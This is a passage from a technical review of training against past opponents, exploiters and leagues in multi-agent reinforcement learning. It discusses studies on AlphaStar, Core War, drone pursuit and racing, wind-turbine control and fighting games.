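Czarnecki and colleagues relate the number of stored opponents an agent needs to the shape of the game. They picture a game as a spinning top, where height represents skill and the width at each height represents how many strategies of similar skill beat each other in cycles. The top is narrow because the best players have few weaknesses, and the bottom is narrow because few strategies lose to everyone. The very long cycles, such as the one in Go, lie in the wide middle. Even in noughts and crosses, for any pattern of wins and losses among 47 strategies, the middle contains 47 strategies that fit it.

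In the simplest version, strategies form layers, and everything in a higher layer beats everything in a lower one. A learner holds a fixed number of strategies and repeatedly replaces one with a new strategy that beats all of them. Suppose one layer consists of rock, paper and scissors. A learner with room for one strategy can go round this layer for ever. If it holds all three, no member of the layer beats them all, so the next strategy must come from a higher layer. (Two would already do here, because no move beats both rock and paper.)

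Czarnecki and colleagues proved that such a learner, once above the widest layer, reaches the top if it can hold as many strategies as there are in the highest layer it has reached. If it starts below the widest layer, it needs to hold as many strategies as that layer contains. The requirement therefore falls as the agents get stronger. An agent that starts by imitating human players, or that uses a search algorithm, begins higher up and may need fewer opponents.

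Real games don't have such clean layers. As a substitute, Czarnecki and colleagues compute the Nash mixture of all strategies, group the strategies it uses into a first cluster, remove them and repeat with the rest. If a population contains a whole cluster, any strategy that beats every member must belong to a stronger cluster, because no strategy can beat the Nash mixture of a set it belongs to. This guarantees one step up, but guaranteeing the next step requires the population to contain another full cluster.

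The experiments used about 1,000 agents per game, most of them search programs of different depths. The learner started with a population of the weakest agents and repeatedly replaced the oldest one with the weakest agent that beat the population on average. Small populations cycled. Above a critical size, which differed between games, the learner reached the best agents in almost every experiment with games that people play for fun. In Blotto, a game from the game-theory literature, the clusters kept growing as agents got stronger, so stronger agents need more opponents. The critical size is hard to know in advance, because measuring the widest layer would mean exploring the whole game.

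Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, looked for the same shape in human play, using games from a collection of over one billion played online. Three-way cycles were most common at ratings between 1300 and 1700. The same learning procedure converged when the population held at least 50 strategies, and no cluster contained many more than 50.

The chess evidence is weaker than one might expect from the number of games. The study treats each band of ratings as a single strategy, which averages out differences in style between players in the same band. Where two bands had no recorded games, the researchers filled in the result predicted by Elo's formula, which can't produce rings. Rings are most common at the ratings where most players are. Real results are also most plentiful there, and small errors in the results between nearly equal bands can create rings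 by chance. Some of the spinning-top shape may therefore come from gaps and errors in the data rather than from chess itself.

### Digital Red Queen

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) varied the memory of past opponents while mutation continued throughout. It used Core War, a game in which small programs share the memory of a simulated computer and each tries to make the others crash. For example, one program may scatter instructions that stop an opponent, while another copies itself faster than opponents can destroy it.

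Each run began with a different program written by a human. In every round, the researchers evolved a new program to do well in a battle against the champions of the last K rounds, and that program became the next champion. To produce mutations, they prompted a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to change a given program in ways that might improve its performance. They grouped programs by how much memory they reached and how many parallel processes they started, and kept the best program in each group available for further mutation. The researchers made 96 runs and compared values of K from 1 to 10.

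With K = 10, the champions formed 77% fewer rings of three than with K = 1. At every value of K, the champions also became more general over the rounds, meaning that they beat or tied with a larger share of 317 human-written programs they had not trained against. Programs evolved against a single human opponent beat or tied with about 28% of human programs on average, while one of the best programs from the longer process beat or tied with 85%.

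The mutation procedure was the same at every setting, so the fall in the number of rings is an effect of memory. Rings formed at K = 1 despite a steady supply of mutants. How much mutation contributed is unknown, because no run changed its rate or went without it. It also differed from mutation in the replicator-mutator equation, which happens regardless of payoffs. The language model's changes were meant to be improvements, and a mutant survived only if it outperformed the existing program of its type.

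Even with K = 1, every round started from all earlier champions as parents, so old strategies could still be mutated after they had stopped serving as opponents. This may help explain why generality rose with K = 1, although Kumar and colleagues suggest that a small but changing set of opponents is enough on its own to favour general strategies.

Champions can form a ring even if training never returns to an earlier strategy. A ring of three can form when just one earlier champion beats a later one and the later champion wins each of the other two matches. The three programs can differ completely, and all can be better than anything from earlier rounds. Training against ten predecessors directly reduces such upsets, so a fall in the number of rings is close to what the training is designed to produce. Kumar and colleagues also recorded each champion's results against the human programs and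 found that this profile changed more slowly in later rounds. Runs that kept repeating the same large cycle would not slow down like this, but the measurement doesn't rule out smaller returns to earlier behavior.

Independent runs also drifted towards similar behaviour, but their code stayed as varied as before. The tendency was weak and showed up only across many runs.

### Comparisons at equal training

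Two studies from 2026 compared past opponents with the latest one outside board games, and in both the latest opponent did surprisingly well.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgilePE*, trained pairs of drones in simulation. The pursuer tries to keep the evader within three metres and inside its field of view, and the evader tries to get out of sight. One method trained each drone against the latest version of the other. A second drew opponents uniformly from all past versions, and a third favoured past versions that the drone tended to lose to. Every drone had 30,000 updates with the same amount of experience. The table shows the share of time the evader was in view when one of the drones followed a fixed script, averaged over two training runs.

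| Opponents in training | Trained pursuer, scripted evader (higher is better) | Scripted pursuer, trained evader (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| **Latest version** | 84.9% | 12.3% |
| **All past versions, uniform** | 83.0% | 6.1% |
| **Past versions, harder ones favoured** | 86.9% | 5.3% |

Memory made no clear difference to the pursuers, but it halved the time that evaders spent in view of the scripted pursuer. The evaders trained against the latest version had forgotten how to handle the scripted pursuer. They were in view 9.5% of the time at the start, 4.0% after 2,000 updates, and 12.3% at the end.

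Against trained opponents from all three methods, however, training against the latest version gave the best average result in both roles. A scripted pursuer is a simple opponent, which a drone may face early in training and later forget how to beat, whereas the other trained drones resemble its most recent opponents. Training against past opponents may therefore help most against the kinds of opponent that no longer appear in training. Two runs per method are too few to be sure, and the ranking of the methods changed with the opponent.

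Quick, Nilsen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control*, used three methods to train a controller for two wind turbines against an adversary that falsifies its sensor readings. In the first, which they call an arms race, each new controller trained against only the latest adversary. The second drew opponents uniformly from all earlier adversaries and ordinary sensor noise, and the third trained both sides at the same time. The researchers tested the best controller from each method against the strongest adversaries.

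The arms race produced the most robust controller. In its worst case, it generated 7.9% more power than turbines without coordinated control, while a controller trained only with ordinary sensor noise generated 39% less. The arms race also showed the most obvious forgetting. Its fourth controller did badly with accurate sensors, and later ones had to relearn that case. The method that kept all past adversaries did best with accurate sensors in nearly every round until the eighth, when it also forgot that case.

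Picking the best controller of each run favours a method whose results vary a lot, because it needs only one good round. Quick and colleagues also warn that other random seeds would almost certainly give different results. The study therefore shows that memory isn't always necessary for a robust agent, but it doesn't show that using the latest opponent is generally better.

### What past opponents cost

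When two current drones flew against each other, both could learn from the same flight, but a flight against a frozen past version trained only one drone. To give every drone equal experience, Tang and colleagues had to run 4,096 simulated arenas for the methods with memory and 2,048 for the one without. For the same amount of simulation, training against the latest opponent would have allowed twice as many updates.

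Many games against old versions also teach the agent little. Suppose each checkpoint is 50 Elo points stronger than the one before, and the agent draws opponents uniformly from its last 100 checkpoints. It then plays 93% of its training games against opponents that it already beats over 90% of the time, namely all but the latest seven. Choosing hard opponents more often reduces this waste. In a game with few cycles among its strategies, though, even well-chosen old opponents may add nothing, since an agent that beats the latest version usually beats the earlier ones too.

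A long memory makes an agent slow to react. If an opponent plays rock for 1,000 rounds and then switches to scissors, fictitious play keeps playing paper for about 500 losing rounds before switching to rock. After 10,000 rounds of rock, the switch would take about 5,000. For the same reason, each new opponent counts for less as the pool grows. If the agent draws opponents uniformly, the thousandth opponent appears in only a thousandth of its games when it joins the pool, even if it is the first to have found a serious weakness.

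## Exploiters, resets and new agents in a league

A league can prepare an agent only for the kinds of opponent it contains. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors league has rock players and paper players but no scissors players. The safest strategy against these two is to play paper two thirds of the time and scissors one third. It earns 1/3 on average against each, so its results inside the league look good, but a scissors player would earn 2/3 on average against it.

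In an evolving population, mutation would supply the missing strategy. League developers have several substitutes, which differ from mutation in how often they introduce new strategies, how likely those strategies are to win and how far they can depart from existing ones.

### Three substitutes for mutation

Population-based training comes closest to the biological model. It trains several agents in parallel and, in its usual form, regularly overwrites weak agents with copies of strong ones, then makes small random changes to the copies' settings, such as the learning rate or the size of a reward. *TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) mentions its success in Quake III Arena Capture the Flag, a team shooter. The method combines selection with something like mutation, but the changes affect how an agent learns rather than what it plays, so a new strategy appears only after more training,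 if at all. Overwriting a weak agent can also delete the only strategy that beats the strongest one.

A reset returns an agent's network to an earlier starting point, such as a network trained to imitate human players. This resembles mutation towards a fixed reference policy, because the starting point doesn't depend on which strategies currently win. In a league, the agent then trains again before a frozen copy joins the pool.

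An exploiter is an agent trained to beat particular opponents. If everyone plays rock, half of all random mutants play scissors and lose, while an exploiter learns to play paper. The exploiter's advantage over random mutation grows with the number of strategies, since a random mutant in a large game is rarely a good counter.

| | Mutation | Population-based training | Reset | Exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
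| **Rate** | Constant | One change per copying round | Set by the developer | One entrant per training period |
| **Direction** | Independent of payoffs | Random change, then selection | Towards a fixed starting point | Towards whatever beats the target |
| **Reach** | Every strategy, in the simplest models | Close to existing agents | The starting point only | Whatever training can find from its starting point |
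| **Afterwards** | Spreads or dies out | Spreads or disappears | Trains again | Remains as a frozen copy |

Cycling can continue even when training keeps supplying new winning strategies. If the main agent trains only against the latest exploiter, the two can keep switching between rock, paper and scissors to beat each other, just as a small population cycles when winning mutants keep taking over. Frozen copies can stop the cycle because they stay in the league permanently. A copy may go unused for days, but if the main agent forgets how to beat it, the matchmaking rule can bring it back immediately.

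### AlphaStar's league

AlphaStar (Vinyals et al., 2019) combined exploiters, resets and frozen copies of earlier agents. For each of StarCraft II's three playable races, the league trained a main agent, a main exploiter and two league exploiters. Main exploiters looked for weaknesses in the main agents, and league exploiters looked for strategies that no player in the league could beat. All 12 agents started from networks trained to imitate human players, but only the main agents later played against humans.

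| | Main agent | Main exploiter | League exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Opponents** | Current main agents and all past players | Main agents, including past copies if the current ones are too strong | All past players |
| **A frozen copy joins the league** | Every 2 billion steps | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | After beating every player in the league in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps |
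| **Reset to the imitation network** | Never | After every copy | After a quarter of copies, at random |

Each agent learned from about 50,000 steps per second, so 2 billion steps took about 11 hours. A main exploiter therefore restarted about once a day or more often, and a league exploiter at least once every two days on average. Over the 44 days of training, the exploiters restarted nearly 300 times or more in total.

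Exploiters trained to win, but they could also enter the league without succeeding if their time ran out. At full speed, the time limits alone would have produced about 1,000 players in 44 days, and the league created almost 900, so many exploiters probably entered this way.

### How matchmaking responds to a new weakness

Main agents played 35% of their games against current main agents. Another 50% were against opponents selected from all past players by prioritised fictitious self-play. The remaining 15% were against past main exploiters and old main-agent copies that the agent could no longer beat. If there were none, those games went to more self-play.

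Prioritised fictitious self-play chooses each opponent with probability proportional to a weight that depends on x, the agent's probability of beating that opponent. AlphaStar's default weight was (1 − x)ᵖ, where a larger p concentrates the games on the hardest opponents. Main exploiters and struggling main agents used x(1 − x) instead.

Suppose a league has 99 old players that the agent beats in 95% of games, and one new exploiter. The table shows how often the agent meets the exploiter as the agent learns to beat it.

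| Weighting | Agent wins 20% | Agent wins 60% | Agent wins 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Uniform** | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| **x(1 − x)** | 3% | 5% | 1% |
| **1 − x** | 14% | 7% | 1% |
| **(1 − x)²** | 72% | 39% | 1% |

With uniform sampling, the agent could win 94% of its games without learning to beat the exploiter. Weighting opponents by (1 − x)² makes the agent spend most of its training on this weakness until it is largely fixed. Vinyals and colleagues describe this weighting as a smooth version of maximising the agent's worst result rather than its average.

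The weighting can also damp a cycle. Imagine a pool with equal numbers of frozen rock, paper and scissors players, and an agent whose probabilities are close to one third. If it plays rock too often, paper players beat it more often and so appear more often as opponents, which makes rock less profitable. Let u(R), u(P) and u(S) be the deviations of the agent's probabilities from one third, as in the calculation for mutation. With ties counted as half a win, the share of games against rock players is

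1/3 + (p/3) (u(S) − u(P)),

and the shares for paper and scissors have the same form. If the agent follows the replicator equation against these opponents, its deviation changes at the rate

du(R)/dt = −(p/3) u(R).

The agent moves straight to equal probabilities. If half its games are self-play and p is 1, it circles, but the swings shrink at a rate of 1/6, as fast as under mutation at μ = 0.056. Uniform sampling from the same pool doesn't shrink the swings, because every strategy then earns zero on average.

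This calculation assumes very small learning steps and up-to-date win rates. It also assumes that the pool already contains all three strategies, so prioritised sampling can damp the cycle in place of mutation, but it cannot supply new strategies.

### The ablations

Vinyals and colleagues tested parts of the system separately in shorter runs of 10 billion steps, with one map and one race. In the first comparison, which had no exploiters, they measured the agents' Elo ratings against a fixed set of test opponents and the agents' lowest win rate against any of their past versions, averaged over training.

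| Opponents in training | Elo | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| **Half self-play, half prioritised** | 1540 | 71% |
| **Self-play only** | 1519 | 46% |
| **Prioritised only** | 1273 | 70% |
| **Uniform over past versions** | 1143 | 69% |

Training against past opponents prevented forgetting, and self-play made the agent stronger. Naive self-play forgot far more than the mixed method but ended only 21 points behind it, which on AlphaStar's rating scale means the mixed method would win about 52% of games between them. Prioritising hard opponents added 130 points over uniform sampling but hardly changed the amount of forgetting.

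A second comparison added exploiters to the mixed method. Main exploiters raised the main agent's Elo from 1540 to 1693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1824. The total gain of 284 points corresponds to winning about 84% of games. However, the test opponents included 20 league exploiters from the full run, which gave an advantage to agents that had trained with exploiters. These runs also don't separate the effect of exploiters from that of resets, because the two were introduced together.

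Human data made an even larger difference. Agents that only started from the imitation network reached 1020. A penalty for moving away from that network, which is a form of the pull towards a reference policy, raised this to 1400. Rewards for following build orders from human games (the order in which a player constructs buildings and units) brought it to 1540. The penalty alone added 380 points, more than both types of exploiter combined. The runs with exploiters also had this penalty and memory of past opponents, so AlphaStar's success can't be credited to any one of the three.

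### Did the full run cycle?

In the full run, Vinyals and colleagues repeatedly computed the Nash mixture over all players created so far. The mixture gave most of its weight to recent players. Player 40, for example, was part of it from day 20, when the player was created, until day 25, when newer players had completely overtaken it. They concluded that the run neither cycled nor got worse.

The win rates between players support this for the main agents. About 200 rings of three, in which each player beat the next in at least 70% of games, consisted only of main agents. About 3 million such rings included at least one exploiter. Even after adjusting for the much larger number of trios with an exploiter, rings were several hundred times rarer among main agents. Exploiters were therefore involved in nearly all the rings, while the main agents kept improving. Czarnecki and colleagues observe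 that rings began to appear as exploiters joined, and they caution that the table of results reflects how AlphaStar was trained rather than the structure of StarCraft.

A count for the whole run can also hide changes over time. *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games* (Marris, Gemp and Piliouras, 2023) re-analysed the table of 888 players separately for early, middle and late training. Its method sorts games with two strategies per player into classes, including cycles like matching pennies. Among four different league players, such a cycle is a ring in which each player beats the next, and a count of trios can miss it.

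None of these measures can detect a weakness that no league player exploits. The main exploiters did worse as the run went on, and the main agents did better against 17 held-out strategies. Vinyals and colleagues took both trends as signs that the main agents were becoming more robust. In *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, Huang, Wu and colleagues rebuilt AlphaStar's league in 2023 and found that its exploiters gradually lost their ability to beat the main agent. But they suspect this happens because free exploration from the imitation network becomes less effective as the opponents get stronger.

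AlphaStar's games against humans support this explanation. Huang and colleagues report that Grandmaster players easily defeated it with uncommon strategies such as the cannon rush, an early attack with cannons built near the opponent's base. The held-out strategies included a cannon rush, so improvement on that test did not guarantee a reliable defence. A league can therefore keep adding agents without adding new threats. AlphaStar's exploiters kept entering on schedule, but late entrants may have contributed little.

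### TStarBot-X and the loss of variety

Han and colleagues at Tencent built a smaller version of AlphaStar's league with one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters. It generated training data at 1/73 of AlphaStar's speed and learned from it at 1/30 of AlphaStar's speed. The main agent kept improving, but in several repeated runs it settled within a few days on an early attack with either Zerglings or Roaches, which are basic ground units. The other agents also used few types of unit.

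This failure is closer to extinction than to cycling, and it happened even though exploiters kept entering the league. Han and colleagues suspected that the cause was too little exploration. Resets may not have helped much because each one led back to the same kind of starting point, and a short period of training from there probably found similar attacks each time.

They therefore gave the exploiters different starting points. They grouped human games by the units or strategies used, and trained a separate imitation network on each group. Some new exploiters started from these networks, and others from earlier exploiters. In terms of mutation, this widened the range of strategies that new agents could reach, rather than just adding new agents more often.

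Rules gave the main agent basic facts, such as which building it needs before it can produce a certain unit, so it could focus its exploration on strategy. In the last 15 of 57 days, a penalty also kept each agent close to a copy of itself from about 12 hours earlier, and progress sped up noticeably.

The final agents, trained on 144 graphics processors, won all 31 of their games against two Master players and one Grandmaster, and four of five against another Grandmaster. These matches tested all the changes together, so they can't show how much the new starting points contributed.

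### Exploiters with an assigned strategy

Huang and colleagues changed where exploiters searched, in a system called ROA-Star. Each new exploiter received a build order from a collection of human games and had to follow it until its next reset. There were two new types:

- **Exploitative exploiters** used build orders with which the main agent already won often. They started from the latest main agent, so they didn't have to catch up with its skill, and searched for small improvements in execution.
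- **Explorative exploiters** used build orders that the main agent executed badly. They started from the imitation network and searched for neglected strategies.

Explorative exploiters resemble the mutation bonus in a learning rule, which is largest for actions the agent rarely plays. Unlike the bonus, they train a neglected strategy before it enters the league, so it is more likely to be a real threat when it first appears.

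The researchers trained five versions of the league for five days each with the same computing resources. They measured each main agent's win rate against its hardest opponent among the other four. Two versions also included opponent modelling, which trains agents to scout and predict the opponent's strategy.

| League | Worst win rate |
|---|---|
| **AlphaStar's exploiters** | 6% |
| **Exploiters with random build orders** | 12% |
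| **Exploiters with selected build orders** | 21% |
| **AlphaStar's exploiters and opponent modelling** | 19% |
| **Selected build orders and opponent modelling** | 50% |

Random build orders doubled the worst win rate, and selecting the build orders nearly doubled it again. Computing resources were equal, so the strategies that exploiters tried seem to have mattered a great deal. However, each figure depends on a single opponent, and opponent modelling, which does not involve new entrants, helped about as much.

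A longer run of 50 days produced an agent that won 32 of 60 games against three professional players. Its win rate fell as the players became more familiar with it and tried more strategies, but none found a strategy that beat it consistently.

### Outside opponents in recent leagues

A league can also include agents that did not come from its own training. The Exploding Kittens study by Ananda Kumar tested how much the share of such opponents matters. It compared two training recipes with the same 30 fixed opponents, including earlier agents, a rule-based bot and a player that moves at random. One recipe had no minimum share for these opponents. In the other, they made up at least 40% of opponent draws, and by the end its agents played almost 60% of their games against them. The table averages over the agents from each recipe that reached the final tournament of 20.

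| | No minimum | Minimum of 40% |
|---|---|---|
| **Win rate of two language models against the agents** | 14.8% | 7.3% |
| **Agents' win rate against the random player** | 89.7% | 93.9% |
| **Agents' win rate against the rule-based bot** | 95.4% | 97.3% |
| **Average rank among the 20 trained agents** | 14.0 | 17.7 |

More training games against fixed opponents halved the language models' success against the agents but made the agents weaker against other trained agents. The language models are the fairest test because the random player and the rule-based bot were also training opponents. Ananda Kumar ran each recipe with only one random seed and tried no other minimum share of games against fixed opponents. These opponents were in training from the start, so the experiment changed how often the agent met existing strategies without changing how often new ones appeared.

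Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, obtained a similar benefit in drone racing with a league that had no exploiters. In each training race, the learner had a 75% chance of racing its own past copies, and otherwise raced opponents from a fixed pool of 20 policies. Four of these had learned to fly fast without seeing other drones, and 16 came from drones that had trained together.

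In 64,000 simulated four-drone races against a mixture of opponents, the league agent completed more of the race than any other type of agent. An agent trained only against its own past copies completed about 80% of the race and was slower, at 5.06 seconds per lap against the league agent's 4.96. When four copies of the same agent raced each other, both methods completed about 90%. The league's advantage appeared mainly with unfamiliar opponents or more drones. It may partly reflect practice, since the mixed races included opponents of the same kinds as the fixed pool. Four-drone racing is also not a two-player zero-sum game, and everyone loses from a collision, so these results are more about safety around unfamiliar drones than about cycling.

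*Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, 2026), a thesis, compares training methods in the fighting game Street Fighter. The league had one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters for each side of the screen. The other methods were PSRO, fictitious self-play, and independent training, in which each agent trains only against the current version of the other. In a variant of independent training, one agent learned much more slowly than the other, which in theory can make play settle at an equilibrium. The table's last column shows how often a newly trained exploiter beat each method's best agent. Each cell gives the figures for the left and right sides.

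| Method | Training steps, millions | Best Elo | Exploiter's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **League** | 647 / 630 | 1682 / 1503 | 94% / 94% |
| **PSRO** | 176 / 161 | 1262 / 1517 | 97% / 88% |
| **Fictitious self-play** | 262 / 244 | 1079 / 1150 | 100% / 95% |
| **Independent** | 46 / 46 | 1082 / 1164 | 96% / 91% |
| **Independent, unequal speeds** | 51 / 46 | 1080 / 919 | 96% / 90% |

The league produced the strongest agent on the left, but it used about 14 times as many steps as independent training. On the right, PSRO did slightly better than the league with a quarter of the steps, and the game's built-in opponent was rated above both. Fictitious self-play was no stronger than independent training despite using over five times as many steps, so training against more past opponents did not help by itself.

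The league's agents were also about as exploitable as those from independent training. Human testers could beat the trained agents fairly consistently by blocking and kicking low at the right moment. Including exploiters in a league therefore doesn't guarantee that the main agent will be hard to exploit.

### Isolating the entry rate

To test whether new entrants have the same effect as mutation, a developer would have to vary how often they arrive and keep everything else the same. Varying the number of exploiters that train in parallel would be better than freezing them more often, which would leave each one less time to train. Each exploiter would need the same number of training steps and the same starting point. The main agent would also need to play the same number of games in every league, with the same share against exploiters. Otherwise, a higher entry rate could help just by giving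 the main agent more practice against difficult opponents.

A second set of leagues could admit the same number of agents, trained against random targets instead of the main agent. Comparing the two sets would show whether new strategies help in general or only when aimed at a weakness.

The results on mutation suggest two possible outcomes. If entrants work like mutation in a very large population playing a zero-sum game, doubling the entry rate should halve the time the swings take to die out. If they work like rare mutants in a small population, the cycling should continue, and doubling the rate should halve the length of each cycle. To tell these outcomes apart, the developer would have to record which strategies the main agent plays during training, as well as its final strength.

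None of these league studies ran such an experiment. AlphaStar's ablations compared leagues with and without exploiters, and Huang and colleagues changed the exploiters' strategies rather than their number. Ananda Kumar looked into a related question, the share of fixed opponents, and found no earlier controlled experiments that tested agents separately against league and outside opponents.

The experiment could be run on a single consumer graphics card. One run of the drone-racing league took about 27 hours on such a card, so testing five entry rates with five random seeds each would take about 28 days, plus the time needed to train the exploiters.
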